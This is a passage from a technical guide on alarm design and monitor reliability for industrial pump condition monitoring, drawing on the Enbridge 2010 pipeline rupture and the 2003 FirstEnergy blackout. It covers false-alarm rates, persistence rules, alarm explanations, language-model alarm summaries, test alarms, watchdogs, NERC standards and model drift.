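Detecting all 20 faults would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 2.2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to 17%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or one false alarm in 49,000 scores. So even if a monitor classifies 99.9% of healthy readings correctly, as its supplier promises, nearly all its alarms may be false.

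Such a monitor can still be worth having. If a hand-held vibration reading costs $50 and a seized pump costs $20,000, checking all 894 alarms costs about $45,000 and could prevent $360,000 of damage, so the plant should check every alarm. But technicians would visit about 49 healthy pumps for each faulty one, and few people could stay careful for long.

### Persistence rules and ranked lists

A persistence rule that requires five high hourly scores in a row delays the alarm by four hours if the fault keeps every score high. An early fault may push the score over the threshold only some of the time, and the delay can then be much longer.

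False high scores also tend to come in bursts, because a hot afternoon or an unusual load lasts for hours. Suppose each one has an even chance of being followed by another, so that the 876 false high scores form about 438 bursts, most of them short. Suppose also that an early bearing fault produces a high score in half of all hours, at random. The table compares three rules, counting each burst once.

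| Rule | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting the bearing fault within 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One high score | 438 | Almost 100% |
| Three of the last five scores high | About 110 | At least 97% |
| Five high scores in a row | About 27 | 31% |

The plant has 28 hours to detect a worn bearing, so a rule that requires five anomalous scores in a row would usually be too slow for this fault. Requiring three of the last five is a better compromise, though it leaves four times as many false alarms. Engineers should test candidate rules on their own past scores, because the result depends on how long bursts of anomalous scores last. No persistence rule removes false alarms whose cause persists, such as drift.

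Ranking the pumps by score gives the maintenance engineer the same amount to read every day, whatever the threshold and however many scores are high. Each morning, the software could list the ten pumps with the highest scores, much as EDF's experts receive a ranked report from TAMIS. A daily list suits slow wear, but it is useless for a blocked inlet because it can delay a warning by up to 24 hours. It also always contains ten pumps, even when all 100 are healthy.

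### How many alarms an operator can handle

Three documents dominate alarm management in process plants: the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and Publication 191 from EEMUA, an association of equipment users. According to a white paper from Digital Refining, IEC 62682 began as an adaptation of ISA-18.2, and all three use similar performance measures. IEC (2022) and EEMUA (2024) have both issued newer editions than the ones the white paper compares.

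Emerson's reprint of an article in the magazine Chemical Engineering lists the following typical targets, which plants base on these documents or copy from them.

| Measure for one operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Alarms an hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms in ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
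| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |

These limits apply to all the alarms at the operator's desk combined. The pump monitor's 876 false alarms a year come to 2.4 a day, less than 1% of the daily target, so a monitor can meet the limits even when 98% of its alarms are false. The limits also depend on most alarms being simple. If every alarm took ten minutes to investigate, as the pump alarms do, the daily target of 288 would take 48 hours of work. Chemical Engineering notes that operators may manage ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time if the alarms are simple. It also notes that some chemical plants produce thousands of alarms a day.

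An alarm flood, in a common definition from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The pump monitor could cause a flood by itself if it scores all pumps on the hour. When a heatwave warms the river, 30 bearing temperatures might exceed their predictions together and produce 30 alarms in a minute. If this happened once a week, it would affect only one ten-minute period in 1,008, well within the 1% target, so only the limit on the worst ten minutes would reveal it. The monitor should send one alarm that lists the 30 pumps and includes an instruction to check the intake temperature.

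IChemE also describes an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. By that definition, a high score that an engineer could look at next week isn't an alarm, so it belongs in the ranked list.

### The Enbridge pipeline rupture of 2010

In July 2010, a crude-oil pipeline split open near Marshall, Michigan. For more than 17 hours, experienced control room staff received correct alarms and explained them away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Pipeline Accident Report* describes the alarms almost minute by minute.

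The leak-detection software used a physical model, not machine learning. It calculated the pipeline's expected flow and pressure, compared them with the meter readings, and raised an alarm when the volumes differed by too much. The case is still relevant to learned monitors because the pump monitor also compares predictions with readings.

The rupture occurred at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Within five minutes, the operator received several pressure alarms and a leak alarm of the highest severity. A leak-software analyst attributed the leak alarm to column separation, a vapour bubble that forms where pipeline pressure is too low. The alarm soon cleared because the shutdown had stopped the flow that the software measured. Two operators told investigators that they then stopped worrying about the low pressure.

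The shift lead who took over that evening said nobody had told him about the leak alarm, and Enbridge, the pipeline's owner, did not require a written handover. His team restarted the pipeline at 4:04 a.m., and the leak alarm had returned by 4:12. A second analyst also diagnosed column separation. Company rules required a shutdown if the operators could not restore the column within ten minutes, but the shift lead followed an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. The team pumped for about an hour, stopped, and pumped for another half hour from 7:20. These two attempts released 81% of the 843,444 gallons spilled. Enbridge learned of the spill at 11:17 a.m., when a gas company worker called.

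#### Why the staff saw a bubble

The second analyst estimated that column separation accounted for three of every five calls he received in a typical shift, while few of the operators had ever experienced a rupture. They practised responding to leaks on a simulator, but one operator said it did not include the leak software's alarms. In guidance for such software quoted by the NTSB, the American Petroleum Institute warns that too many alarms reduce a system's credibility and may create complacency.

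The software could not tell the two conditions apart either. A large loss of oil leaves a void in the pipe, which the software displays as column separation. The second analyst called the alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. So the rupture produced the indication that led the staff to dismiss the alarm.

It was also unclear who was responsible for deciding whether to restart. The analysts' flowchart left that decision to the operator, but the operators expected the analyst to declare an alarm "valid" or "false", and the supervisor on call also deferred to the analyst. The operator said "Something about this feels wrong" to a colleague at the receiving terminal after the second attempt.

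#### What could have separated the two explanations

The control room operators already had most of the information they needed in elevation profiles, pressure trends and alarm logs. The NTSB found that the operators had not checked these first to rule out a leak.

| Evidence | Expected with a vapour bubble | Expected with a rupture | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Usually high ground | Any terrain | Fairly flat; a net rise of about 30 feet to the next pumping station |
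| Earlier alarms | Perhaps others at the same place | No particular pattern | Three blamed on column separation in the previous year, none near Marshall |
| Pressure after the estimated filling time of 20 minutes | Rises | Stays low | Never above 3 psi during the first restart |
| Oil delivered | Catches up once the pipe is full | Stays well below the amount pumped | 71,062 gallons received, with about 396,000 an hour going in |

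The last two rows were the strongest evidence. The shift lead had predicted that the pipe would fill in about 20 minutes, and it did not. Under Enbridge's own procedure, a volume difference was a confirmed leak if it exceeded 10% or came without a matching rise in pressure.

Such evidence can far outweigh experience. To take invented numbers, suppose one leak alarm in 200 comes from a rupture and the rest come from bubbles. Suppose also that pressure stays near zero long after the filling time in every rupture but in only one bubble in 100. Among 200 alarms, one rupture and about two bubbles would show that pattern, so seeing it raises the chance of a rupture from 0.5% to about a third. That would justify keeping the pumps off while someone checked.

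At 10:16 a.m., a shift lead on the next shift asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk the pipeline. The manager didn't think so, partly because "we haven't had any phone calls." Residents had been calling 911 about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but the dispatchers never contacted Enbridge.

The right evidence is easier to pick out after an accident, and a better display might not have been enough. The NTSB also blames poor training and a habit of exceeding the ten-minute limit. Enbridge adopted that limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when its staff also diagnosed column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour. Still, an alarm that showed the competing explanations next to the evidence for each would have made it harder to accept column separation as the cause without checking.

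### Whether explanations improve decisions

At Marshall, a plausible explanation made the decisions worse. Explanations on a monitor's display could do the same, so their value depends on what operators do after seeing them. Studies of industrial monitors often don't measure what operators do.

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues tested a dashboard with staff from a large coal-fired plant at Boxberg in Germany. An autoencoder flagged unusual periods in the plant's records. For each period, the dashboard showed similar past events, each sensor's share of the autoencoder's error, the actual and expected readings, and the related alarms. In September 2023, they demonstrated the dashboard to a group of operators and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees to people with 40 years at the plant.

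All five participants called the dashboard very helpful and gave the highest rating to the chart of sensor shares, which they said would help them decide where to send a field operator. They also liked seeing actual readings next to expected ones, because their existing screens made that comparison slow. Their suggestions included a visible threshold and plain names in place of coded sensor labels.

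These opinions about design are useful, but Dix and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure any decisions. The dashboard ran on exported data, so nobody had to act on an alarm. The favourite feature, a chart that operators found very helpful, ranks sensors by raw error. With Fung and colleagues' deep networks, that method put the right component first in only 24% to 39% of detected manipulations, so operators who follow the chart could regularly look in the wrong place.

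*Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes WaXAI, a University of Bristol system that combines two detectors with four explanation methods. On data from the SWaT water-treatment plant, the detectors together caught all but one of 41 attacks, so the researchers recommend using both. The article describes no test with operators. Using both detectors also adds their false alarms together. Two pump monitors that each had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and never raised the same false alarm, would produce 1,752 false alarms a year. The University of Bristol says the team is developing a score for the "perceived correctness" of explanations, but a convincing explanation could score high even if it is wrong.

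An explanation can describe a model perfectly and still be a poor guide to the machine's condition. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a rotary valve in a dairy plant and presents its explanations as a way to build trust. The steps it lists do not include a test with maintenance staff. One of the models is interpretable and matched the labels in every test case. But no accepted measure of wear exists for this valve, so the researchers labelled a record abnormal if its vibration was at or below a fixed level, as it was in 45% of the records. The explanations correctly recovered that rule, so they give a technician no independent reason to believe that the valve is worn.

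#### A test that can detect harm

A fair experiment needs false alarms as well as real ones, because otherwise an explanation that merely makes operators accept every alarm will look like an improvement. Suppose operators review 20 real and 20 false alarms, and for each alarm, a randomly chosen half of the operators also see its explanation. The results might look like this.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
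|---|---|---|
| Technician sent for a real alarm | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Technician sent for a false alarm | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 27 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The explanation made operators more willing to act but worse at telling real alarms from false ones. With the plant's yearly mix of 18 real and 876 false alarms, it would lead to about three more correct responses and 263 more unnecessary ones. At $50 a visit, the extra responses could still be worthwhile, but a plant can get the same effect more cheaply by telling technicians to check every alarm. An explanation should help them recognize which alarms are real.

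The test should also record how long each decision takes and include some explanations that point to the wrong sensor. If operators follow the wrong explanations as readily as the correct ones, they are relying on the chart without checking it.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

An operator relies on the monitor by acting when it raises an alarm and by not checking a pump when it doesn't. Operators can do either too much or too little. Overreliance means trusting the monitor more than its record justifies, for example by replacing a healthy bearing because of a false alarm or by skipping inspections because there are no alarms. Disuse means ignoring a monitor that could help, which is how operators usually respond when most alarms are false.

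If a plant raises the alarm threshold until most alarms are real, operators may start to trust the monitor in general, although it now misses more faults. Displays therefore need to show both the share of alarms that inspections confirmed and the share of each type of fault that the monitor missed. Operators can then judge separately how far to trust an alarm and the absence of one.

Suppose a pump has a 1% chance of a bearing fault and a 1% chance of a diffuser fault, and its monitor detects 90% of bearing faults but no diffuser faults. If there is no alarm, the chance of a bearing fault falls to about 0.1%, while the chance of a diffuser fault stays at 1%. The message "no alarms" doesn't show this difference, so the display should read "no sign of bearing faults; diffuser faults not monitored".

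People also have little reason to question silence, because it is pleasant. The operators at Boxberg describe a good shift as one with little or no activity. At Marshall, the staff relied on silence twice, first when the leak alarm cleared and later when nobody telephoned. The NTSB concluded that they had misread the lack of outside reports as evidence that the pipeline was intact. The lack of calls would have been good evidence only if people who smelled oil knew to call Enbridge. Operators can also misread silence inside the control room, as in Ohio in 2003, when they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in order.

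An alarm should stay open after the score falls below the threshold until someone has found out why it fell. If this happens on pump 37, the bearing may have recovered, but the pump may also have stopped or the sensor may have failed.

### Summaries written by language models

Operators at Boxberg suggested adding a short text summary of the charts. Dix and colleagues added one that uses rules to fill gaps in a fixed template. Text produced this way is easy to check because the rules limit what it can contain, but its wording can still mislead. This template described any anomaly score above a 75th-percentile threshold as "very high". If the percentile covers all past scores, a quarter of them would have been described that way.

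A language model can write a more natural summary and include more context. The software gives the model the scores, the sensor shares and relevant pages from manuals or repair records, and prompts it to write a paragraph. For pump 37, it might write, "Bearing wear caused by poor lubrication. Replace the bearing within 48 hours." This reads like a good engineer's diagnosis, but the detector found only that vibration was three standard deviations above its prediction. The model may have taken the bearing wear, the poor lubrication and the 48-hour deadline from a manual or made them up.

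The analysts at Marshall added something similar to the leak alarm. Their task was to check whether the software was working correctly, but they supplied a cause, and one of them proposed a remedy, which the rest of the team accepted. A fluent summary that comes with every alarm can have the same influence.

Developers can test whether a summary reflects the detector's output by changing the alarm record. If they swap the vibration and flow errors, the summary should be about flow instead of bearings. If they mark the vibration reading as six hours old, the summary should mention its age. If they remove the repair records, any claim that depended on them should disappear. A summary that stays the same after such changes doesn't describe the alarm. Developers should repeat each test several times because a language model can word its answer differently each time.

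Four rules would limit the harm that a language model's alarm summaries can cause. Software should check every number and sensor name in the summary against the alarm record and block the summary if any differ. The summary should present any cause as a possibility and link to the document it came from. The action and its deadline should come from the plant's written procedure, never from the language model. The alarm should appear immediately, without waiting for the summary, because the model may run on a business network that is down when the alarm occurs.

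A language model is probably safest on the maintenance engineer's screen, where it could find earlier repairs on similar pumps, because the engineer has hours to check the sources. A template is better for an operator who has only minutes to act.

### A pump alarm, item by item

The alarm below is for pump 37, running at half load, and is raised when three of the last five scores are high. In this example, the plant has already cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. All the text comes from a template.

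| Item | Text on the display | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "Pump 37: vibration high for this load" | It names the pump and the symptom in plain words and does not claim a cause |
| Action | "Send a technician for a hand-held vibration reading by 22:00. The pump may keep running." | The operator knows what to do and how urgent it is |
| Evidence | "3.2 mm/s at 14:00; expected 2.0, normally within 0.4. Bearing temperature, current and flow near expected values." | The operator can compare it with the gauges, which a score of 2.6 would not allow |
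| Possible causes | "Hand-held reading near 3.2: possible bearing wear. Near 2.0: suspect the sensor." | The next check separates the rival explanations |
| Escalation | "Above 4.5 mm/s: switch to the standby pump." | The operator need not wait for the technician if the pump gets worse |
| Track record | "Past year: inspections confirmed 18 of 106 alarms like this." | It discourages both blind trust and dismissal |
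| Monitor | "All 100 pumps scored at 14:00. Diffuser faults not monitored." | The operator knows what silence from the other pumps means |
| Responsibility | "Operator to acknowledge by 14:15. Maintenance engineer closes after inspection." | A falling score cannot close the alarm, and the next shift will still see it |

The operator should be able to read the first two rows from across the control room. The other rows can go below in smaller type, with a graph of actual and expected vibration over the past week. The full list of sensor shares can be one click away, since the evidence row already shows the reading that matters.

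If the technician measures 2.1 mm/s, the engineer records a sensor fault, and the alarm counts as a false alarm about the pump, though it is still useful for the monitor. If the reading is 3.3 mm/s, the plant has about two days to fit a new bearing. Either result is added to the alarm's track record, so the next operator who sees this alarm can judge it with slightly better figures.

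## Finding out that a monitor has stopped working

The best-documented case of a monitor that stopped silently comes from FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. Its control room lost its alarms on 14 August 2003, and the operators did not realise for more than an hour. The software contained no learned model, but a learned monitor needs the same kind of alarm path and can lose it in the same way.

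### FirstEnergy's alarms on 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy's operators watched their transmission lines through an energy management system, a group of servers that collects measurements from the grid, displays them and raises alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives this sequence of events, in local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
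| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives. The alarm program stalls soon afterwards. |
| 14:20–14:25 | Some remote terminals in substations stop working. Each failure sends an automatic page to the IT staff. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about a line that tripped and reconnected at 14:27. FirstEnergy has no alarm or log entry for it. |
| 14:41 | The server that runs the alarm program fails, and its programs move to a backup server. IT staff receive a page. |
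| 14:54 | The backup server fails. IT staff receive another page. |
| 15:05 | The first of three key lines trips. |
| 15:08 | IT staff finish restarting the main server. The alarms stay frozen. |
| 15:32 | The second key line trips. |
| 15:41 | The third key line trips. |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working. |
| 16:06 | The blackout begins to spread beyond control. |

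The alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until it overflowed the program's buffers. When the main server failed, the automatic transfer moved the stalled program to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. A backup server protects against broken hardware, but not against a fault that is transferred with the program.

According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, engineers at GE Energy, which supplied the system, needed about eight weeks to find the cause. Two processes had written to the same data structure at the same time, and the corrupted data put the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds and had never appeared in more than three million hours of operation. A GE manager doubted that more testing would have revealed it. Operators therefore need a way to notice such a fault when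 it happens, even if the system was tested before installation.

The restart at 15:08 looked successful because startup diagnostics confirmed that the server and all its expected processes were running. The IT staff didn't ask the control room whether alarms were arriving again, and they didn't learn of the problem until 15:42. They then discussed a cold restart of the whole system, which later proved to be the only cure, but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the restart.

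There had been signs of the failure. Several paper charts in the control room took their readings from the failed servers, so their pens drew flat lines at the last valid value. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported this. The regional grid coordinator, a nuclear plant, AEP and FirstEnergy's own field staff all phoned with relevant information. The operators discounted much of it because it conflicted with their own screens, which showed no alarms. The operator dismissed AEP's 14:32 report as either inaccurate or irrelevant to his system.

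### The regional coordinator's state estimator

The regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to catch problems that a single utility missed. Its state estimator, a program, combined measurements with a model of the network to work out the voltages and power flows across the grid. Other software used the results to test whether the grid could survive the loss of another line. The estimator normally ran every five minutes.

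At about 12:15, its results stopped matching the measurements because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic runs while he looked for the problem. He corrected the line's status and had good results from both programs by 13:07. He then went to lunch, forgetting to switch the automatic runs back on.

Someone discovered the mistake at about 14:40. By then another line had tripped, but the model treated that one as in service too, so the estimator could not reach a solution. Staff did not learn that this line had tripped until they phoned a neighbouring coordinator at about 15:30. The tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

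Both repairs ended without a check that monitoring had resumed. The analyst had checked that the estimator could produce a good result, and FirstEnergy's IT staff had checked that the server was running. The task force lists the lack of procedures for testing monitoring tools after repairs among FirstEnergy's failings. For the pumps, a sensible rule is to keep a monitor repair open until a test alarm has reached the operator's display and the next scheduled scores have arrived without a manual start.

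### The other causes of the blackout

The blackout affected about 50 million people, and the alarm failure was only one of its causes. The task force also blames FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its system's weaknesses, its failure to trim trees, and inadequate support from the regional organisations. All three key lines tripped because they touched overgrown trees, while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings.

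Working alarms would have alerted the operators to the first line trip an hour before the cascade, though they would not have kept the lines away from the trees. Even with that warning, the operators might have underestimated the danger, because FirstEnergy didn't routinely analyse what losing another line would do.

### Which checks would have exposed the failures

Several simple checks can reveal that a monitor has stopped, but each covers only part of the path.

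| Check | What it would have exposed in 2003 | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Process heartbeat: a program regularly signals that it is running | Both server failures | The stalled alarm program, if the signal came from a part that still worked |
| Input freshness: software compares the time of each reading with the clock | Line statuses that had no live link to MISO's estimator | The alarm stall, because FirstEnergy's inputs stayed current |
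| Stuck-value test: software looks for readings that stop changing | The flat lines on the charts | The alarm stall and the estimator's missing runs |
| End-to-end test alarm: a known artificial event passes through the whole path | The alarm stall, the stalled copy on the backup, and the failed restart | The estimator, which needed a test of its own |
| Independent watchdog: a separate device warns when an expected signal does not arrive | The server failures, and the stall if the device waited for test alarms | The stall, if the device checked only that programs were running |
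| "Monitor unavailable" on the display | Nothing by itself, but it would have made AEP's call harder to dismiss | Any failure that no other check had detected |
| Notice to operators as well as IT | The failed terminals from 14:20 and the failed servers from 14:41 | The alarm stall before the first page |

FirstEnergy's automatic pages promptly reported the terminal and server failures, but only to IT staff, who didn't tell the operators that the servers had failed. FirstEnergy said the IT staff did not know until 15:42 that the alarms had failed. The system could have been set up to raise an alarm if its own alarm program failed, but FirstEnergy's was not.

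A heartbeat is much more useful if the program sends it only after finishing a piece of work. A program stuck in a loop can't send that signal, and neither can an estimator that nobody has started. For the pumps, the signal could include the number of pumps scored, so that "100 of 100 at 14:00" confirms that the program ran and scored every pump.

Checks for stale input should use the timestamp from the equipment that took the reading. If the link to a pump fails, some software repeats the last reading with a new timestamp, so six-hour-old data can look current.

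A stuck-value test needs a limit on matching readings in a row that suits the sensor. Suppose a vibration reading has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the one before it, after rounding. Five matches in a row then have a chance of about 1 in 3 million. If 400 sensors each send a reading every second, they produce about 35 million readings a day, so a limit of five would cause about ten false warnings a day. Ten matches in a row would almost never occur by chance. The test must also ignore pumps that are switched off, because their vibration is constant.

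### How often to send a test alarm

If FirstEnergy had sent a test alarm through its system every ten minutes, a missing test alarm would have revealed the failure by 14:37 at the latest, 28 minutes before the first key line tripped at 15:05. The alarm program stalled after 14:14, and it had certainly stalled by 14:27, when a line tripped without producing an alarm. A test every half hour would also have been in time, but an hourly one might not have been. If the last successful test had been at 14:14, the next would have come at 15:14.

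In general, the longest time that a broken alarm path can go unnoticed is

$$t_{\text{blind}} = T_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{wait}}$$

where $T_{\text{test}}$ is the time between tests and $t_{\text{wait}}$ is how long the software waits for a test alarm before declaring it missing. With a test every ten minutes and a two-minute wait, the limit is 12 minutes.

If FirstEnergy's operators had known about the failure, they could have searched their screens by hand until it was repaired, since most of the data were still valid. This would have been slow, especially while both servers were down, when a screen could take as long as 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. They could also have asked AEP and MISO, which still received FirstEnergy's data, to watch the lines for them. At the least, they would have had a reason to take the phone calls seriously.

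A test every ten minutes produces 144 test alarms a day, half of the 288 alarms that an operator should receive from all sources. Software should therefore receive the test alarms and notify the operator only when one fails to arrive. This does not test the loudspeaker or the screen, so the operator should also see, hear and acknowledge one test alarm at the start of each shift.

The pump monitor also needs a slower test, because an artificial event sent straight to the alarm server bypasses the data feed and the model. The plant could add an imaginary pump to the historian and alternate three hours of obviously faulty readings with three hours of healthy ones. Since the monitor raises an alarm when three of the last five scores are high, this would produce one alarm every six hours. If the monitor stopped just before a bearing fault began, about six of the 28 hours available for detecting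 the fault could pass before a missing test alarm revealed the stoppage. The count of hourly scores would reveal most stoppages much sooner.

Such a test shows that a gross fault can get through. It doesn't show that the model can still recognise a subtle one.

### When silence is evidence of a failure

False alarms have one benefit. If a monitor normally produces them at a known rate, a long silence suggests that it has stopped. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the pump monitor produces 2.4 false alarms a day. If they occur independently, the chance of none in $t$ days is

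$$P(\text{silence}) = e^{-2.4t}$$

For five days, the probability is $e^{-12}$, or about 6 in a million. An operator who has had five quiet days should therefore ask for a test of the monitor. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute gave similar advice after the blackout, as The Register reported: "If we see a system that's behaving abnormally well, we should probably be suspicious."

The calculation depends heavily on assuming that false alarms are independent. In the earlier example, they came in bursts of two on average, which leaves more quiet days between bursts, as the table shows.

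| Setting | Separate alarms or bursts a day | Chance of five quiet days | Quiet days needed for a chance below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent alarms | 2.4 | 6 in a million | 3 |
| Bursts of two on average | 1.2 | 0.25% | 6 |
| Alarm only if three of the last five scores are high | 0.3 | 22% | 23 |
| One pump alone, independent alarms | 0.024 | 89% | 288 |

There are 438 bursts a year, and each has a 0.25% chance of being followed by five quiet days, so a quiet spell this long happens by chance about once a year. If the monitor stops working once every two years, about one in three of these spells will be due to a stopped monitor. A quiet spell therefore justifies sending a test alarm, which takes minutes, but not shutting anything down.

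The persistence rule prevents most false alarms, but it also makes silence much less informative. Operators can learn almost nothing from a single pump's silence, so they cannot use this method to detect that pump 37 has dropped out while the other 99 continue.

Engineers can recover some of the information by logging every score that exceeds a second threshold, set below the one that raises an alarm. If 1% of healthy scores exceed this lower threshold, the log should gain about 24 entries a day. Even if the entries came in bursts of ten, the chance of three days without any would be below 1 in 1,000. An empty log points to a problem in the data or the model, while a missing test alarm points to a problem in the alarm path.

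### The North American rule

In North America, companies that operate electricity transmission lines or keep supply and demand in balance must now have an alarm process monitor that notifies their system operators when the alarm processor fails. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets this rule in Requirement R4 of *TOP-010-1(i)*, and its *IRO-018-1(i)* places the same duty on regional coordinators.

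According to *Standards Subject to Future Enforcement* (Coyne, 2018), both standards became enforceable on 1 April 2018, more than 14 years after the blackout. They still appear to be in force. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) lists standards with effective dates up to October 2029 for the Texas regional body and includes no replacement for either one.

NERC's rule would have required more than FirstEnergy's pager alerts, which went only to IT staff. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples of suitable monitors, and states that the alarm process monitor must not fail at the same time as the alarm processor. However, the drafters removed the word "independent" from the requirement, and the monitor is allowed to be an application within the same system. An application on the servers that failed at 14:41 and 14:54 would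 have failed with them, so a cautious buyer should still insist on separate hardware.

The requirement sets no deadline for the notice and doesn't mention test alarms. A company may use operator logs, printouts or system specifications to show that it complies. A specification shows only what the designer intended, so an auditor learns more from a log entry that shows when someone deliberately stopped the alarm processor and when the operators received the notice.

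Other parts of TOP-010-1(i) deal with the kinds of trouble that MISO had. Companies must have criteria for the quality of their data, which may include whether a reading has updated within a set time, and must show that quality to their operators. Transmission operators must do the same for the results of analysis such as state estimation. The standard does not apply to a plant with 100 cooling-water pumps, but the plant could copy R4 into its purchase contract and add a 12-minute deadline.

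### Monitors disconnected by software changes

An alarm path can also break while every program in it keeps running. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, documents 18 such cases in software that checks the inputs, outputs and actions of applications built on large language models. In each case the monitor was in place and the application worked normally, but the relevant evidence did not reach the monitor or did not lead to the right decision. In one, a detector correctly found a forbidden text pattern, but the software around it had no step that used this result to block the text, so the text went through.

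Liao sorts the cases into four types. The pump examples in the table are invented.

| Break in the path | How it could happen to the pump monitor |
|---|---|
| The evidence moves to a new place | A historian upgrade renames the vibration signal, and the monitor keeps reading the old name |
| A correct result leads to no action | A new alarm server discards messages with the monitor's priority code |
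| Two sources disagree and the software uses the wrong one | A value typed in during calibration continues to override the live reading |
| A new input lies outside the monitor's view | The plant installs five more pumps, and the display still reads "100 of 100 scored" |

To confirm each case, Liao placed a known test item only in the part of the software that had changed. The test checked whether the item reached the monitor and, where the monitor was meant to trigger an action, whether that action followed. Liao compared this method with simpler ones on five of the cases. Ordinary application tests passed in all five, and checking only whether the item reached the monitor would have missed the problem in two. A plant should likewise follow a test reading all the way to the operator's display.

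The study can't show how common these failures are, because Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce, and industrial software may have more of them or fewer. It also compares a faulty version with a repaired one without establishing that an earlier version worked, so it isn't evidence that updates broke working monitors. In eight of the 18 cases, the gap concerned a new type of input. A later search of 300 recent software changes confirmed one more case, and three candidates are still being examined.

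The mechanism is still a good reason to test the monitor after every change to the historian, the network or the alarm server. Testing with the imaginary pump is not enough, because its signal may keep its name when the real pumps' signals are renamed. A technician should take a few real pumps out of monitoring, feed a known high reading through each of their signals, and confirm that the alarm names the right pump. If the upgrade changed all 400 signals, a script can check that each one still carries live data from the right sensor.

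### Who watches the watchdog

A watchdog can stop silently too, and adding a second one to watch the first only moves the problem. Regular tests limit it. If a watchdog fails $\lambda$ times a year and a technician tests it every $T$ years, it is out of action for about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

of the time, because a failure occurs on average halfway between tests. Suppose the watchdog fails once in five years and the pump monitor stops twice a year. With a yearly test, the watchdog is out of action 10% of the time, so about one stoppage in ten goes unreported, or one every five years. With a monthly test, the figure falls to one every 60 years.

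This assumes that the monitor and the watchdog fail independently. If the watchdog also fails in one stoppage out of ten, perhaps because both use the same power supply, an unreported stoppage again occurs about every five years, even with monthly tests. Giving the watchdog its own power supply and network connection would then help far more than testing it more often.

The display can act as the last safeguard if it shows "monitor unavailable" by default. Each successful test alarm would clear that message for 12 minutes, after which a timer in the display would bring it back. The message would therefore return even if the monitor, the network and the watchdog all failed together. The display itself could still freeze while showing that all is well, as FirstEnergy's charts froze at their last values. A clock with a moving second hand beside the message makes a freeze easy to see, and the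 operator can compare it with the clock on the wall.

The monthly test should cover the people as well as the equipment. A technician stops the scoring program without warning the shift, and a colleague in the control room records when the display changes, when an operator notices, and whom the operator calls. Maintenance staff should be ready to inspect the pumps by hand during the test. The test ends only when a new alarm has reached the display, so that staff don't repeat MISO's mistake by forgetting to restart the monitor.

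## Finding out that a running monitor no longer detects faults

A monitor can score all 100 pumps on time and deliver every test alarm, yet still miss a worn bearing. Heartbeats and watchdogs don't reveal this, because the monitor is still running. Plant staff have to watch for changes that stop a model from detecting faults, and regularly test the monitor with known faults.

### Five ways to lose a fault

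The examples here all start from the same fault. A worn bearing raises pump 37's vibration at half load from 2.0 to 3.2 mm/s, a rise of three standard deviations. The monitor the plant originally accepted scores this at 2.625, above the threshold of 2.

A monitor can miss faults when the process changes but its model is not updated. Suppose the plant fits stiffer mountings, and healthy vibration at half load drops to 1.6 mm/s while the model still predicts 2.0. The same bearing wear now raises vibration to only 2.8, so the error is 2 instead of 3, the score is 1.375, and the monitor raises no alarm. The average healthy score rises only from 1 to 1.25, which is easy to overlook. The clearest evidence of the change is that vibration errors on the refitted pumps now average −1 instead of 0, but squaring the errors hides this. Developers should therefore plot each sensor's average error with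 its sign.

People also raise thresholds to reduce false alarms. Suppose the wear adds 0.04 mm/s every hour, and the monitor raises an alarm when three of the last five scores are above the threshold. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 delays the alarm from 28 hours, just within the plant's limit for bearing faults, to 35 hours, which is too late to replace the bearing before it seizes. People notice that there are fewer alarms, but the display doesn't show the seven-hour delay.

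Regular retraining can stop a monitor from detecting a slow fault. Suppose vibration on pump 37 rises by 0.1 mm/s a month, and every three months the developer retrains that pump's model on the latest three months of data. The model's prediction rises with the wear, so the error never exceeds about 1.1 standard deviations. After 18 months the pump vibrates at 3.8 mm/s, and the monitor has not raised an alarm. With the original model, the error would have reached 5.4 standard deviations.

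A new or recalibrated sensor can have a similar effect immediately. If the replacement reads 20% low, it shows the worn bearing's 3.2 mm/s as 2.56, and the score is 0.87. The average error on that one pump shifts on the day the sensor is changed, so a hand-held reading before and after every change would catch the problem.

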